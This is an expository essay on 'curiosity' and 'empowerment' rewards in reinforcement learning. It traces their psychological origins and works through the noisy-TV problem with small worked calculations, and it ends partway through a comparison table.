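# Curiosity and empowerment rewards as test cases for psychological names in reinforcement learning

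## Intrinsic rewards and the psychological words used for them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The score usually reflects success at a task, for example by counting points in a game or measuring how close a robot's hand is to a cup. Since about 1990, researchers have also built programs that generate part of the score themselves, for instance by adding points whenever something unexpected happens. They have named several of these scores after human traits and conditions, including "curiosity", the best known, and "empowerment". The names are convenient, but they lead readers to expect from the program what they would from a curious or empowered person, and it is not obvious that the formulas justify this. Judging whether they do requires some technical vocabulary and some history, because the words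 entered computer science by quite different routes.

### Agents, rewards, and what happens when rewards are rare

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent. At each time step, it receives an observation, which may show only part of the true state of its surroundings, and chooses an action. It then receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that links its observations to its actions, and the agent learns by adjusting this policy to increase its total reward over time. Most systems maximise a discounted sum, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so a reward counts for less the later it arrives.

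In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) placed an agent in a version of the video game Doom, on a map of nine rooms joined by corridors. At each step, the agent received the current image and the three before it, all in grey and 42 by 42 pixels. It could move forward, move left, move right or do nothing. The reward was 1 for reaching a vest in one fixed place and 0 at every other step. An attempt lasted at most 2,100 steps, and even a perfect player needs about 350 to reach the vest from the farthest room.

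If a maze gives a reward only at the exit, an agent that starts out moving at random will almost never reach it. Until it does, every reward it receives is zero, so the learning procedure has no basis for favoring one action over another. Researchers call such rewards sparse. One remedy is to add a small reward by hand for each correct corridor, but that requires someone who already knows the route, and Pathak and colleagues point out that for many real problems nobody can write such a reward.

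The other remedy is an intrinsic reward, which the learning algorithm computes itself, unlike an extrinsic reward, which the task supplies. In the Doom experiment the agent maximised the sum of the two, and the extrinsic part was zero nearly all the time. Pathak and colleagues sort most intrinsic rewards into two families. The first rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. Its simplest member is the novelty bonus, which is larger the less often the agent has visited a state. The second concerns the agent's knowledge of how its surroundings respond to it. Its simplest member is the prediction-error reward, which equals the error in the agent's prediction of its next observation.

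Adding such a term leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of the field, explains in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (2012) that the learning process works the same way wherever the reward comes from. He quotes the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who wrote in 1991 that the mechanism for ordinary goal-directed learning would also serve for curiosity and boredom, with no need for a separate system. A "curious" agent may therefore differ from an ordinary one only by one extra term in a sum, and the psychological name applies primarily to that term.

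Barto also cautions that "agent" refers only to the component that learns from reward, not to the whole animal or robot. He places the critic, the part that issues the reward, in the agent's "environment", even though in an animal it would be inside the nervous system. Anyone who calls an agent curious therefore needs to say which part of the system is supposed to be curious.

### Two meanings of "intrinsic"

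Psychologists used the term "intrinsic motivation" before reinforcement learning researchers did. In the 1940s and early 1950s, Clark Hull's influential theory of motivation held that all behaviour serves to reduce drives such as hunger, thirst and pain, either directly or because the animal has learned to associate the behaviour with such relief. Several findings were hard to reconcile with this theory. Hungry rats sometimes explored a new space before eating, and rats would cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys pressed a bar for the chance to look out of a window. In 1950, Harry Harlow found that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at mechanical puzzles without any reward, and the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan credit that study with the first use of "intrinsic motivation". Barto follows Ryan and Deci in defining the term as doing something because it is inherently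 interesting or enjoyable.

In robotics and reinforcement learning, "intrinsic" often means that a reward arises inside the machine. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan say this confuses intrinsic with internal, and they use a child's homework to show the difference. A child who works to escape punishment has a motive that is both external and extrinsic. A child who works because good marks will lead to a dream job has an internal motive, since no one else is applying pressure, but it is still extrinsic because the homework is a means to something else. Only a child who does the homework for fun has an intrinsic motive.

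They propose that a motive is intrinsic when it depends on comparing pieces of information with one another, regardless of what the information is about. Under this definition, a reward for surprising observations is intrinsic because the surprise can come through any sensor. A reward for keeping a robot's battery full is not, even though the robot may well compute it on board, because it depends on one particular channel measuring energy. Barto doubts that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards can be cleanly separated. He places rewards on a continuum according to how directly the behaviour they encourage contributes to evolutionary success, with eating near one end and play near the other.

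The engineering definition, a reward the algorithm computes for itself, is the one that fits the formulas, and it does not include enjoyment. Barto notes that standard reinforcement learning does not associate reward with any feeling of pleasantness. A reader from psychology who sees "intrinsically motivated agent" may assume, without noticing, that the agent feels enjoyment.

### Curiosity: from Berlyne's laboratory to Schmidhuber's controllers

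Much of the modern study of curiosity goes back to Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist at the University of Toronto. It puzzled him that higher animals spend so much time on sights and sounds that do them neither good nor harm. He found that the properties that draw exploration mostly involve comparison, namely novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity. He called them "collative" variables because each depends on collating one stimulus with another or with what the animal expected. He suspected that conflict was the common cause behind them. By conflict he meant a situation that calls up two or more incompatible responses while the brain lacks the information to choose between them.

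Berlyne also distinguished two kinds of exploration, a distinction that matters a good deal for the machines that came later. In *Curiosidad y exploracion* (1970), the Spanish translation of his 1966 *Science* article, he described specific exploration, in which an animal troubled by a lack of information looks for the information it is missing. He called the discomfort that triggers this search curiosity. In diversive exploration, an animal looks for stimulation from any source that offers roughly the right amount of novelty or change, as a bored person might switch on the radio. Berlyne thought this second kind had causes quite separate from curiosity.

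One of his experiments shows what "specific" means. People saw a blurred picture and could press a key to replace it. In the preliminary results, a sharp version of the same picture was a more effective reward for pressing the key than a sharp picture of something else. Both sharp pictures were new to the viewer, but only the first resolved the viewer's uncertainty about the blurred one. The effect was larger when the blur was moderate, so that viewers could begin to guess but could not yet recognise anything.

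In *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, Kidd and Hayden (2015) credit Berlyne with two types of curiosity, specific and diversive. In *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022) traced the terms page by page and found that Berlyne had applied them to exploration. Other authors later wrote of "diversive curiosity", and several have since questioned whether it is curiosity at all. Ady and colleagues modelled machine curiosity on the specific kind, partly to distinguish their aims from those of most work in the field.

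Berlyne and several of his contemporaries also held that interest peaks at an intermediate level of complexity. In a 1957 experiment that Barto describes, William Dember and his colleagues let rats run a figure-eight track with horizontal stripes on the walls of one loop and vertical stripes on the other. To a running rat, horizontal stripes look nearly constant, while vertical ones flicker past. Rats that first preferred the horizontal stripes tended to switch to the vertical ones, but rats that first preferred the vertical stripes rarely switched. Dember proposed that animals prefer stimuli slightly more complex than those they are used to, and that much more complex stimuli confuse or even frighten them.

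In *The psychology of curiosity* (1994), the economist and psychologist George Loewenstein gave the best-known account of curiosity as a response to missing information. He described it as a kind of deprivation that comes from perceiving a gap in one's knowledge. On this account, curiosity works rather like hunger. A little information increases it, and enough information satisfies it, so the person stops looking. People must notice a gap to be curious about it. Kidd and Hayden cite a study of trivia questions that fits the theory. People were most curious about an answer when they had some idea of it but little confidence, and least curious when they had no idea or felt sure.

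Psychologists have not agreed on what "curiosity" covers, which matters when comparing a formula with the word. Kidd and Hayden acknowledge the disagreement and roughly describe curiosity as a drive state for information. In one of their examples, a monkey works at a colour task to earn a look at its surroundings. It may want the view for its own sake, or it may expect to see something useful. An observer can't tell which, and so can't tell whether the monkey's curiosity is "true or ersatz" if curiosity has to be intrinsic.

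Schmidhuber brought the word "curiosity" into reinforcement learning with two papers in 1991. One of them, *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991), describes a system with two main parts. A world model predicts the next input from the current input and action, and a controller chooses the actions. Machine learning researchers already routinely used prediction errors to correct models, and nobody calls that curiosity. Schmidhuber also used the prediction error as a reward for the controller, so that the controller would seek situations the model predicted badly. As the model learned to predict those situations, its errors and the reward would shrink, and the controller would turn to something else, which is the "boredom" in the title.

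Schmidhuber's companion paper, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), identifies a weakness in rewarding prediction error. Some parts of the world contain irreducible noise, where the errors never shrink no matter how much data is collected. Schmidhuber therefore changed the reward to one for learning progress, meaning improvement in the predictions, and defined curiosity as "the desire to improve a predictor" of the environment's reactions. Schmidhuber (2010) dates the error version to 1990 and the improvement version to 1991, so "curiosity" was used for two different formulas within about a year.

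*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* cites only works on neural networks, control and learning algorithms. It doesn't cite Berlyne or anyone else who studied curiosity in people or animals. Schmidhuber wrote about psychological forerunners later. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) names one in Jean Piaget's account of how children fit new experiences into old schemas, and revise the schemas when the experiences don't fit, but calls the account too informal to program. By 2017, references to psychology were part of how such rewards were presented. Pathak and colleagues introduce their reward with the example of a three-year-old amusing herself in a playground, cite psychologists for "intrinsic motivation" and "curiosity", and then define the agent's curiosity as a prediction error.

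### Competence and control: White's "effectance"

Some psychologists responded to the monkeys and their puzzles by adding to Hull's list of drives, proposing a drive to explore, a drive to manipulate, and even a drive for activity. Robert White, a psychologist at Harvard, thought this would broaden the idea of a drive until it meant nothing. According to Barto's summary, White (1959) argued in *Motivation reconsidered* that these urges do not arise from a bodily deficit and have no definite climax, as hunger does in a meal. They can also reward an animal by increasing, whereas a drive is supposed to reward it by decreasing.

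White grouped the urges under competence, by which he meant effective interaction with the environment, and called the motive behind them effectance. He described effectance as what the nervous system and muscles tend to do when no urgent bodily need occupies them. For example, a baby may shake a rattle over and over. On White's view, the rattle holds the baby's attention because shaking it makes something happen.

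Barto writes that White's view of competence greatly influenced him and his colleagues when they began to build reinforcement learning agents that practise reusable skills with no particular task in mind. He contrasts this with Schmidhuber's view that intrinsic motivation exists to improve a model of the world. Barto thinks prediction is useful because it helps with control. For example, we can't change the weather, but we can take an umbrella when rain is forecast. He concedes that Schmidhuber would say control is useful because it helps with prediction, and he leaves the dispute open.

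Research on intrinsic rewards still draws on psychology. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (2025) starts from self-determination theory, Deci and Ryan's account of motivation, which treats competence as a basic human need. The paper seeks ways to state that need formally and calls for tests of the resulting models in people and machines. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) uses "competence-focused" for agents that maximise empowerment or control. Empowerment had more mixed origins than this term suggests, since the term makes it look like a descendant of White's effectance.

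### Empowerment: bacteria, bank accounts and Othello

"Empowerment" was an established term in psychology well before it named a quantity that programs compute. The community psychologist Julian Rappaport made it a leading idea of his field in the 1980s, defining it as the process through which people, organisations and communities gain mastery over their own affairs. In Marc Zimmerman's later account, empowered individuals believe they can influence events, understand their social and political setting, and act to change it. Tenants who organise and win a say in how their building is run have become empowered in this sense, because both their circumstances and their beliefs about themselves have changed.

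Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, gave "empowerment" its technical sense in two papers of 2005. They wanted a single measure of how good a situation is for an agent, which nobody would have to redesign for each new task, and they looked for what very different cases had in common. *Empowerment* lists the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and the money in a person's bank account. Each is good to have because it gives more options: the bacterium can go to more places, the chimpanzee has more choice of mates, and the person can do more things. The paper also cites the board game Othello, in which the discovery of "mobility", the number of moves open to a player, was a breakthrough in strategy. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv discuss only one forerunner at length, James Gibson, a psychologist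 of perception who held that animals see the world in terms of what they can do in it. Their account of the idea's origins doesn't mention community psychology or White.

Empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into its later observations. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv illustrate it with two small cases in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same observation has no empowerment. An agent that can reliably bring about either of two states, and can tell them apart, has one bit. The measure depends on what the agent could do, not on what it does, so an agent that sits still can score as high as a busy one. Klyubin and colleagues summarize the advice as "keep your options open", other things being equal.

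The measure shares with Rappaport's and Zimmerman's usage the idea of influence over one's surroundings, but it has no term for what the agent believes about itself or for the community it belongs to.

### What a name may claim

A researcher who watches the Doom agent keep entering rooms it has not seen before might call it curious. The researcher could mean this as a stronger or weaker claim about the agent.

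Read literally, a psychological name means that the agent has the trait. On this reading, the Doom agent wants to know what is behind the next door, just as a child wants to know what is in a locked room.

On a functional reading, the name means that the mechanism plays the role the trait plays in people or animals. Curiosity leads a child to handle unfamiliar toys and so learn how they behave. If a reward term leads a robot to handle unfamiliar objects and so get better at predicting how they behave, it plays the same role, whether or not the robot wants anything.

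On an as-if reading, the name means only that the agent behaves, within some range of situations, as if it had the trait. Klyubin and colleagues come close to this reading when they imagine evolution selecting creatures by their empowerment. Such a creature would not need to know about the measure; it "would just behave as though it maximizes empowerment". An observer who saw it avoid dead ends might go further and say that it behaves as if it liked to have options. That could be accurate even if nothing in the creature's head corresponded to options or to liking. But it would be accurate only over some range of situations, and the claim is hard to check if the speaker doesn't state that range.

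Authors seldom say which reading they intend, and their wording can shift from one to another. Schmidhuber puts "bored" in quotation marks when he describes the controller, then defines curiosity as a "desire" without quotation marks. Pathak and colleagues use "curiosity" at one point for a number that the algorithm computes and at another for a condition of the agent, which "will always remain curious" about leaves moving in the wind.

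One way to test a name is to look for a dissociation, a situation in which the reward and the trait produce different behaviour. In the nine rooms of the Doom map, a prediction-error reward and a child's curiosity might both lead to the next door, and as long as they do, watching the agent does not show how far the name can be trusted. The standard candidate for a dissociation is the noisy TV, an example that Pathak and colleagues credit to Schmidhuber's 2010 paper. It is a source of endless unpredictable observations with no bearing on the task, such as a screen of white noise on a wall of the maze. An agent can never predict the next picture, so it keeps earning a prediction-error reward for as long as it watches. Whether this is a dissociation also depends on what curious people do in front of such a screen, which the reward formula cannot establish and experiments must.

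## What a prediction-error reward pays for, in mathematics

We can answer part of the noisy TV question without an experiment, because a reward is a formula. We can calculate how much total reward an agent gets for watching noise and how much it gets for learning something, then compare the two. For a single pixel, we can do this by hand.

### Two parts of one error

Suppose the agent forecasts a number f and then observes the actual number x. The usual prediction-error reward is the squared difference:

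r = (x − f)²

For an image, the reward is the sum of the squared differences over all the pixels. Some versions take the square root of that sum. Others, including the one in the Doom experiment, compare features that a neural network extracts from the image.

Now let x vary at random around an average m, with variance σ², which is the average squared distance of x from m. The error x − f equals (x − m) + (m − f). Squaring this produces a cross term, 2(x − m)(m − f), which averages zero because x − m averages zero. That leaves

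expected reward = (m − f)² + σ²

The first term measures how far the forecast lies from m, the best possible forecast. Learning shrinks this term, eventually to zero. The second term is irreducible noise. It doesn't contain f, so improving the forecast can't change it. *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard names, epistemic for the first term and aleatoric for the second. A prediction-error reward adds the two together, and the sum alone doesn't show how much came from each.

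### A fair-coin pixel and a white one

A pixel on the noisy TV is either white (1) or black (0), and a fair coin decides its colour at every step, so m is 0.5 and σ² is 0.25. If the agent has already learned that the coin is fair, it always predicts 0.5 and has nothing left to learn about this pixel. Whichever colour comes up, the prediction is off by 0.5, so the reward, which is the squared error, is 0.25. The agent receives this reward at every step for as long as it watches.

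A second pixel is always white, but the agent doesn't know this. It starts with a forecast of 0.5, and after each look it moves the forecast halfway towards what it saw, to 0.75, then 0.875, and so on. The squared error starts at 0.25 and falls by a factor of four with each look, to 0.0625, then about 0.016. The whole series adds up to 0.25 / (1 − 1/4), or about 0.33, so the agent can never earn as much from the white pixel as the 0.5 it earns from two steps of static.

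The first look gives the same reward at both pixels, and every later look gives more at the static, so the static has the higher discounted return for any discount factor γ above zero. With γ at 0.99, endless static has a return of 0.25 / (1 − 0.99), which is 25, while the white pixel's is still about 0.33. Lowering γ only narrows the gap.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) uses a screen of 200 such pixels. If the reward were the sum of squared errors, a screen of static would yield 50 per step and a fixed picture of the same size about 67 in total, both 200 times the figures for one pixel. The screen's size matters more when the agent has other things to learn about. If a building has 10,000 learnable pixels spread over its walls, learning all of them yields about 3,333, and the 200-pixel screen of static yields as much in 67 steps. The paper instead uses the square root of the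 summed squares, so its screen of static yields about 7.07 per step. Under that measure, two steps of static yield exactly as much as a fixed picture can in total, and static overtakes the picture on the third step.

The agent in this example already has the best possible model of the static and still receives the reward, so the reward doesn't depend on a flaw in its model.

### The same pixels under other rewards

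The table compares five intrinsic rewards on the two pixels, again for an agent that knows the coin is fair.

| Reward | Formula | Fair-coin pixel | White pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | (x − f)² | 0.25 per look, for ever | 0.33 in total |
| Surprise | −log₂ q(x) | 1 bit per look, for ever | 1.79 bits in total |
| Novelty bonus, counting places | 1/√N | 1/√N on the Nth look | 1/√N on the Nth look |
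| Learning progress | expected error before an update, minus expected error after it | 0 | 0.25 in total |
| Information gain | uncertainty of beliefs before a look, minus uncertainty after it | 0 | 1 bit in total |

In the formula for surprise, q(x) is the probability the agent had assigned to what it then saw. An event with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise, and one with probability 1/4 carries 2 bits. The fair coin therefore gives a reward of 1 bit every time. For the white pixel, the agent gives white probabilities of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, so the surprises are 1, 0.42 and 0.19 bits. They total about 1.61 bits, which is again less than the 2 bits from two looks at the static. Replacing squared error with surprise doesn't help because average surprise also has a part that shrinks as the forecast improves and a part, the entropy of the coin, that doesn't depend on the forecast.

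A novelty bonus depends on a visit count instead of a forecast. N is the number of times the agent has been in a state, counting the present visit, so the bonus depends on what the programmer counts as a state. If a state is the agent's location, the bonus shrinks in the same way at both pixels, from 1 to 0.71 to 0.58 and so on, so it neither favors nor avoids the noise. If a state is a whole picture, the 200-pixel screen has 2²⁰⁰ possible states, more than 10⁶⁰. The static will almost never show the same picture twice, so N stays at 1 and the agent gets the full bonus at every step.

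Learning progress rewards only the fall in expected error. The coin's expected error is 0.25 before and after every look, so the reward is zero. At the white pixel, the rewards are 0.25 − 0.0625, then 0.0625 − 0.016, and so on. When these are added up, the errors between the first and the last cancel, so an agent's total reward from a pixel is the first error minus the last, which can't exceed the first error.

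Information gain applies to an agent with beliefs, meaning probabilities over hypotheses about how the world works, which it revises by Bayes' rule. The reward is the drop in the entropy of those probabilities. An agent certain that the coin is fair has only one hypothesis about it, so no flip can change its beliefs. For the white pixel, suppose the agent starts with equal belief in "always white" and "always black". The first look removes all its uncertainty and gives a reward of 1 bit, and later looks give none. This agent learns in one step, unlike the forecaster that moved halfway each time.

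Both zeros in the coin column assume that the agent already knows the coin's bias. An agent that considers every possible bias equally likely expects about 0.28 bits of information from the first flip and about 0.007 bits from the hundredth, although the surprise of each flip is still close to 1 bit. Under learning progress, an agent that first forecasts 0.9 for the fair coin has a removable error of (0.9 − 0.5)², or 0.16, and earns that much in total as its forecast settles at 0.5. Under these two rewards, an unfamiliar TV is therefore worth watching only for a while.

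### From error to improvement

Schmidhuber gave two reasons in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* for moving from prediction error to learning progress. One was noise, and the other was that some parts of the world are learnable but hard, and a sensible system would deal with the easy parts first. He saw that both problems require estimating what further learning would achieve.

Schmidhuber's solution adds a confidence module, a second predictor that learns how large the world model's error usually is in a given situation. After each action, the world model adjusts to the new observation, and then the confidence module adjusts. The reward is the drop in the module's estimate of the error, and it is negative when the estimate rises. At the fair-coin pixel, the estimate settles at 0.25, so the reward goes to zero. Schmidhuber reported a test in an artificial world of 100 states that reacted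 partly at random and partly by fixed rules. With this reward, the model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search.

He later extended the idea from forecasts to descriptions. *Driven by Compression Progress* argues that a short explanation of the past usually rests on a regularity that also helps to predict the future, so an intelligent system should want to compress the history of its inputs. The agent is rewarded for improving that compression. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe the reward as the reduction in total description length when the compressor updates, with the old and new compressors applied to the same history. A record of 1,000 fair coin flips takes about 1,000 bits under any compressor, so it offers no progress. A record of 1,000 looks at the white pixel also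 takes 1,000 bits if the agent stores each look separately. Once the agent notices that they are all white, it can store just that rule and the number of looks in about 10 bits, and it earns the saving of about 990 bits once.

A reward that avoids noise can still be a poor guide to exploration. Viteri and colleagues also construct a world with two buttons in which one of the plans that score best on compression progress misses evidence that another plan would collect.

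### Knowledge-seeking agents

Some theorists have studied the same question for idealised agents that have unlimited computing power and hold beliefs about a very large class of possible worlds. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, describes three such "knowledge-seeking" agents, all developed by Laurent Orseau and his collaborators. The Shannon agent maximises surprise in bits. The Square agent's reward is minus the probability it had assigned to what it observed. The third agent maximises information gain.

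For the Square agent, a fair coin flip is worth −0.5 and a pixel it can predict perfectly is worth −1, so it also does better at the static. Yet both the Square and the Shannon agents seek knowledge successfully in some worlds, and Aslanides and colleagues explain which. The agent's probability for an observation e is a weighted average over its hypotheses:

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e)

Here w(ν) is the agent's belief in hypothesis ν, and ν(e) is the probability of e if ν were true. Suppose every hypothesis is deterministic, so that ν(e) is always 0 or 1. Then ξ(e) can lie strictly between 0 and 1 only if the agent is unsure which hypothesis is true, and an observation it thought unlikely always rules out some hypotheses. The first look at the white pixel, for example, carried 1 bit of surprise and 1 bit of information. If the hypotheses allow for chance, surprise and information gain can differ.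 Under the agent's own beliefs, expected surprise equals expected information gain plus the average entropy of the noise. For a coin the agent knows to be fair, the expected information gain is zero and the entropy of the noise is 1 bit.

In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau acknowledged that his 2011 agent worked only in deterministic worlds. It could mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter fixed this in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (2013) with an agent that maximises information gain. They proved that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take, and that it doesn't treat noise as information.

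Orseau and colleagues also observed that the Shannon and Square objectives favour noise. Viteri and colleagues (2026) worked out every optimal policy in one small environment, where an agent makes one permanent choice between a random display and a sensor that reveals whether an alarm will ever ring. For every discount factor between 0 and 1, every policy that maximises either objective chooses the display, even though the agent knows exactly how random it is. Information gain favours the sensor for the same discount factors.

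Even without noise, an agent's choices also depend on how the reward measures a change of belief. In another example from Viteri and colleagues, an agent can learn four independent yes-or-no facts at once, or learn three of them one after another and never learn the fourth. Information gain gives 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second. A different reward, which Orseau and colleagues also considered, adds up how far each probability moves. The agent starts with 16 equally likely possibilities. Learning all four facts at once raises the probability of one possibility from 1/16 to 1 and lowers the other fifteen to 0, a total movement of 1.875. Learning one fact halves the number of possibilities and moves the probabilities by a total of 1, so three facts in a row earn 3. An agent maximising this reward would choose the second option and never learn the fourth fact, because three separate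 updates move its probabilities more in total than one large update.

### Learning progress measured on a single flip

The learning-progress reward for the coin is zero because the calculation uses expected errors, which average over every possible flip. A real agent sees only one flip at a time, so it has to estimate its progress. The method that takes the least computation is to measure the model's error on that flip, train the model on it, measure the error on the same flip again, and use the difference as the reward. Bhaskara and Wang trace this version to Schmidhuber's second 1991 paper, although his main design used the confidence module's running estimate instead.

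Suppose the halfway forecaster is no longer given the fact that the coin is fair, and treats the static as it treated the white pixel. Its forecast is 0.5, the coin comes up white, and the forecast moves to 0.75. The error on that flip falls from 0.25 to 0.0625, so the agent receives a reward of 0.1875 for progress. But the forecast has become worse, because the expected error on the next flip has risen from 0.25 to 0.3125. If the next flip is black, the forecast drops to 0.375 and the agent receives a further 0.42.

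The static keeps yielding reward indefinitely. Over a long run, the forecast is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its squared error on each new flip averages 1/3. Each update removes three quarters of that error, so the "progress" averages 0.25 per step, the same as the plain prediction-error reward gave for static. The white pixel yields 0.25 in total. Slower learning reduces the false reward but doesn't remove it. If the forecast moves only a hundredth of the way towards each observation, the static yields about 0.005 per step, and its total still passes the white pixel's after about 50 steps.

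The model is tested on the same flip it has just learned from. If the agent tested each update on a fresh flip, the gains and losses would average out to zero. Bhaskara and Wang give two related reasons to distrust the single-flip version. One observation is a poor estimate of the noise level, and the error after an update approaches the true noise level only as the model finishes learning. Noise can also produce a reward in another way in their own implementation, which sets negative rewards to zero. An estimate that fluctuates around zero then has a positive average.

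Several designs replace the single flip with some kind of average. Schmidhuber's paper proposed, in addition to its main design, a network that learns the average change each situation causes in the world model's output. The reward is the size of that average. Coin flips push the forecast up as often as down, so their average effect is close to zero, while the white pixel pushes it up every time. The agent has to average the pushes before taking the size, because taking the size of each push first would reward static again.

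Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, train a separate network to predict the previous model's average error. They compare this prediction with the current model's error on a new observation, before the model has trained on it. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, they prove that the resulting reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. They call this relationship monotone, but a lower bound is weaker than that. It guarantees a large reward when the agent learns a lot, but also allows a large reward when the agent learns only a little. They also prove that without the averaging, the reward can be negative while the agent gains information, so a single sample can penalise learning as well as reward noise.

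A third approach estimates the noise and subtracts it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues have the network predict both the average and the variance of the next observation, then subtract the predicted variance from the squared error. Bhaskara and Wang train a "critic" to estimate the error that will remain once the model has learned all it can, and reward only the error above that estimate. With a correct estimate, the fair-coin pixel gives a reward of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 at every step, and the white pixel still gives its full 0.33. Setting the estimate to zero gives the plain prediction-error reward, and setting it to the error just after the update gives the single-flip version. The weak point is the estimate, because the agent has to learn that the coin is fair by watching the static, and until it does, the static may continue to produce reward.

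### From the best plan to actual behaviour

These calculations describe an agent that maximises its reward perfectly. For prediction error, they rule out the explanation that an agent gets stuck watching a noisy TV because it learns poorly. If watching static maximises the reward, a more capable learner should settle on it sooner.

These mathematical results don't establish how any particular agent will behave after training. The agent may never encounter the screen. Its network may also be too small to learn a complicated but regular pattern, in which case the pattern keeps producing reward as noise would. Viteri and colleagues also distinguish what a reward favors from what a trained agent does, and they add that a learning algorithm may pick up evidence during training that its final policy would never have sought. Even a good formula can fail in practice. Learning progress gives no reward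 for flipping a coin whose odds are already known, but an agent that estimates that progress from single flips can still end up watching static.

In *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts*, Schmidhuber (2006) writes that babies and scientists lose interest both in what they can predict and in what they expect to stay unpredictable despite some effort. Learning progress has this property by construction, but we need experiments, rather than algebra, to find out whether babies and scientists have it.

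## What the empowerment measure pays for, in mathematics

An agent rewarded for prediction error never stops getting reward from television static, because it can't predict the next picture. It can't affect the next picture either, and the empowerment measure depends on what an agent can affect. Applying that measure to the television requires a way to count influence in bits.

### From entropy to channel capacity

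The entropy of an observation S is the average surprise it will cause:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits, and a certain outcome has 0. Someone who knows which action A the agent took may be less uncertain about what the agent will observe. The uncertainty that remains, averaged over the actions, is the conditional entropy H(S|A). The difference between the two is the mutual information between action and observation:

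I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a small room and can step up, down, left or right. If it takes each step equally often, it is equally likely to end up in any of four places, so H(S) is 2 bits. The step determines the place, so H(S|A) is 0 and the mutual information is 2 bits. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) uses a similar case to explain the two terms. H(S) is large when the agent's actions lead to many different places, and H(S|A) is small when each action has a predictable result.

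If the same agent always steps left, its next observation is certain and the mutual information is 0, although the room hasn't changed. Mutual information therefore reflects the agent's habits as well as its situation. To remove the habits, Klyubin and colleagues take the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions would produce:

C = max over p(a) of I(A;S)

Here p(a) is the probability of choosing action a. Engineers call C the channel capacity, which originally meant the greatest rate at which a sender can reliably get information through a noisy communication line. In the empowerment measure, the action is the message sent and the later observation is the message received. In the small room, C is 2 bits even for the agent that always steps left.

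Noise lowers the capacity. Suppose a lamp has a faulty switch, and one time in ten the lamp does the opposite of what the agent chose. If the agent chooses "on" and "off" equally often, the lamp is on half the time and H(S) is 1 bit. Whichever the agent chose, some uncertainty remains:

H(S|A) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47

The mutual information is therefore about 0.53 bits. An agent that chose "on" nine times in ten would get only about 0.21 bits. The even mixture gives the highest value, so the capacity is 0.53 bits. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes empowerment as the logarithm of the effective number of states an agent can bring about. Two to the power of 0.53 is about 1.44, so the faulty switch gives the agent about 1.44 effective states.

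For a screen of 200 fair-coin pixels, H(S) is 200 bits, far more than in the room or at the lamp. But knowing what the agent did doesn't help predict the static, so H(S|A) is also 200 bits. The difference H(S) − H(S|A) is therefore 0 however the agent chooses its actions.

### Sequences of actions

Some actions matter only in combination or after a delay, so Klyubin and colleagues define empowerment over n actions in a row:

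Eₙ = max over p(a₁…aₙ) of I(A₁…Aₙ; S after n steps)

The agent fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance, and each possible sequence counts as a single action. In a world without randomness, H(S|A) is 0, and H(S) is largest when all reachable observations are equally likely. Empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of observations the agent can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment – an Introduction*. On an open grid, an agent that can step in four directions or stay put has 3,125 possible sequences of five actions. They end in only 61 cells, so its 5-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits.

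That shortcut doesn't work when the results of actions are random. Researchers then usually use the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, published in 1972. It starts by giving all action sequences equal probability, then repeatedly raises the probability of those whose results differ most from the average result.

The empowerment of a sequence of actions is not the sum of the empowerment of its single steps. In an example from Belikov, an agent presses one of two buttons, 0 or 1, and sees no effect. It then presses again, and a display shows 1 if the two presses differed and 0 if they matched. If the first press was random and nobody remembers it, the second press on its own doesn't help to predict the display, but the two presses together determine it, so the 2-step empowerment is 1 bit.

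### Three televisions

Hou and colleagues distinguish a noisy TV that is already on from one the agent can switch on with a remote. The remote changes the empowerment calculation because it lets the agent's actions affect the picture.

Three televisions have the same 200-pixel screen. The first shows static whatever the agent does. The second has a remote with eight buttons, each of which brings up its own fixed picture. The third also has eight buttons, but each press brings up a new random picture, which stays until the next press. The agent can always choose not to press a button. Its forecaster takes the button press as input, and learns a fixed picture at the same halfway rate as the white pixel.

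| Television | Prediction error (summed squares) | Empowerment (one step) |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 50 per step, for ever | 0 bits |
| Eight fixed channels | about 533 in total, then nothing | 3 bits, for ever |
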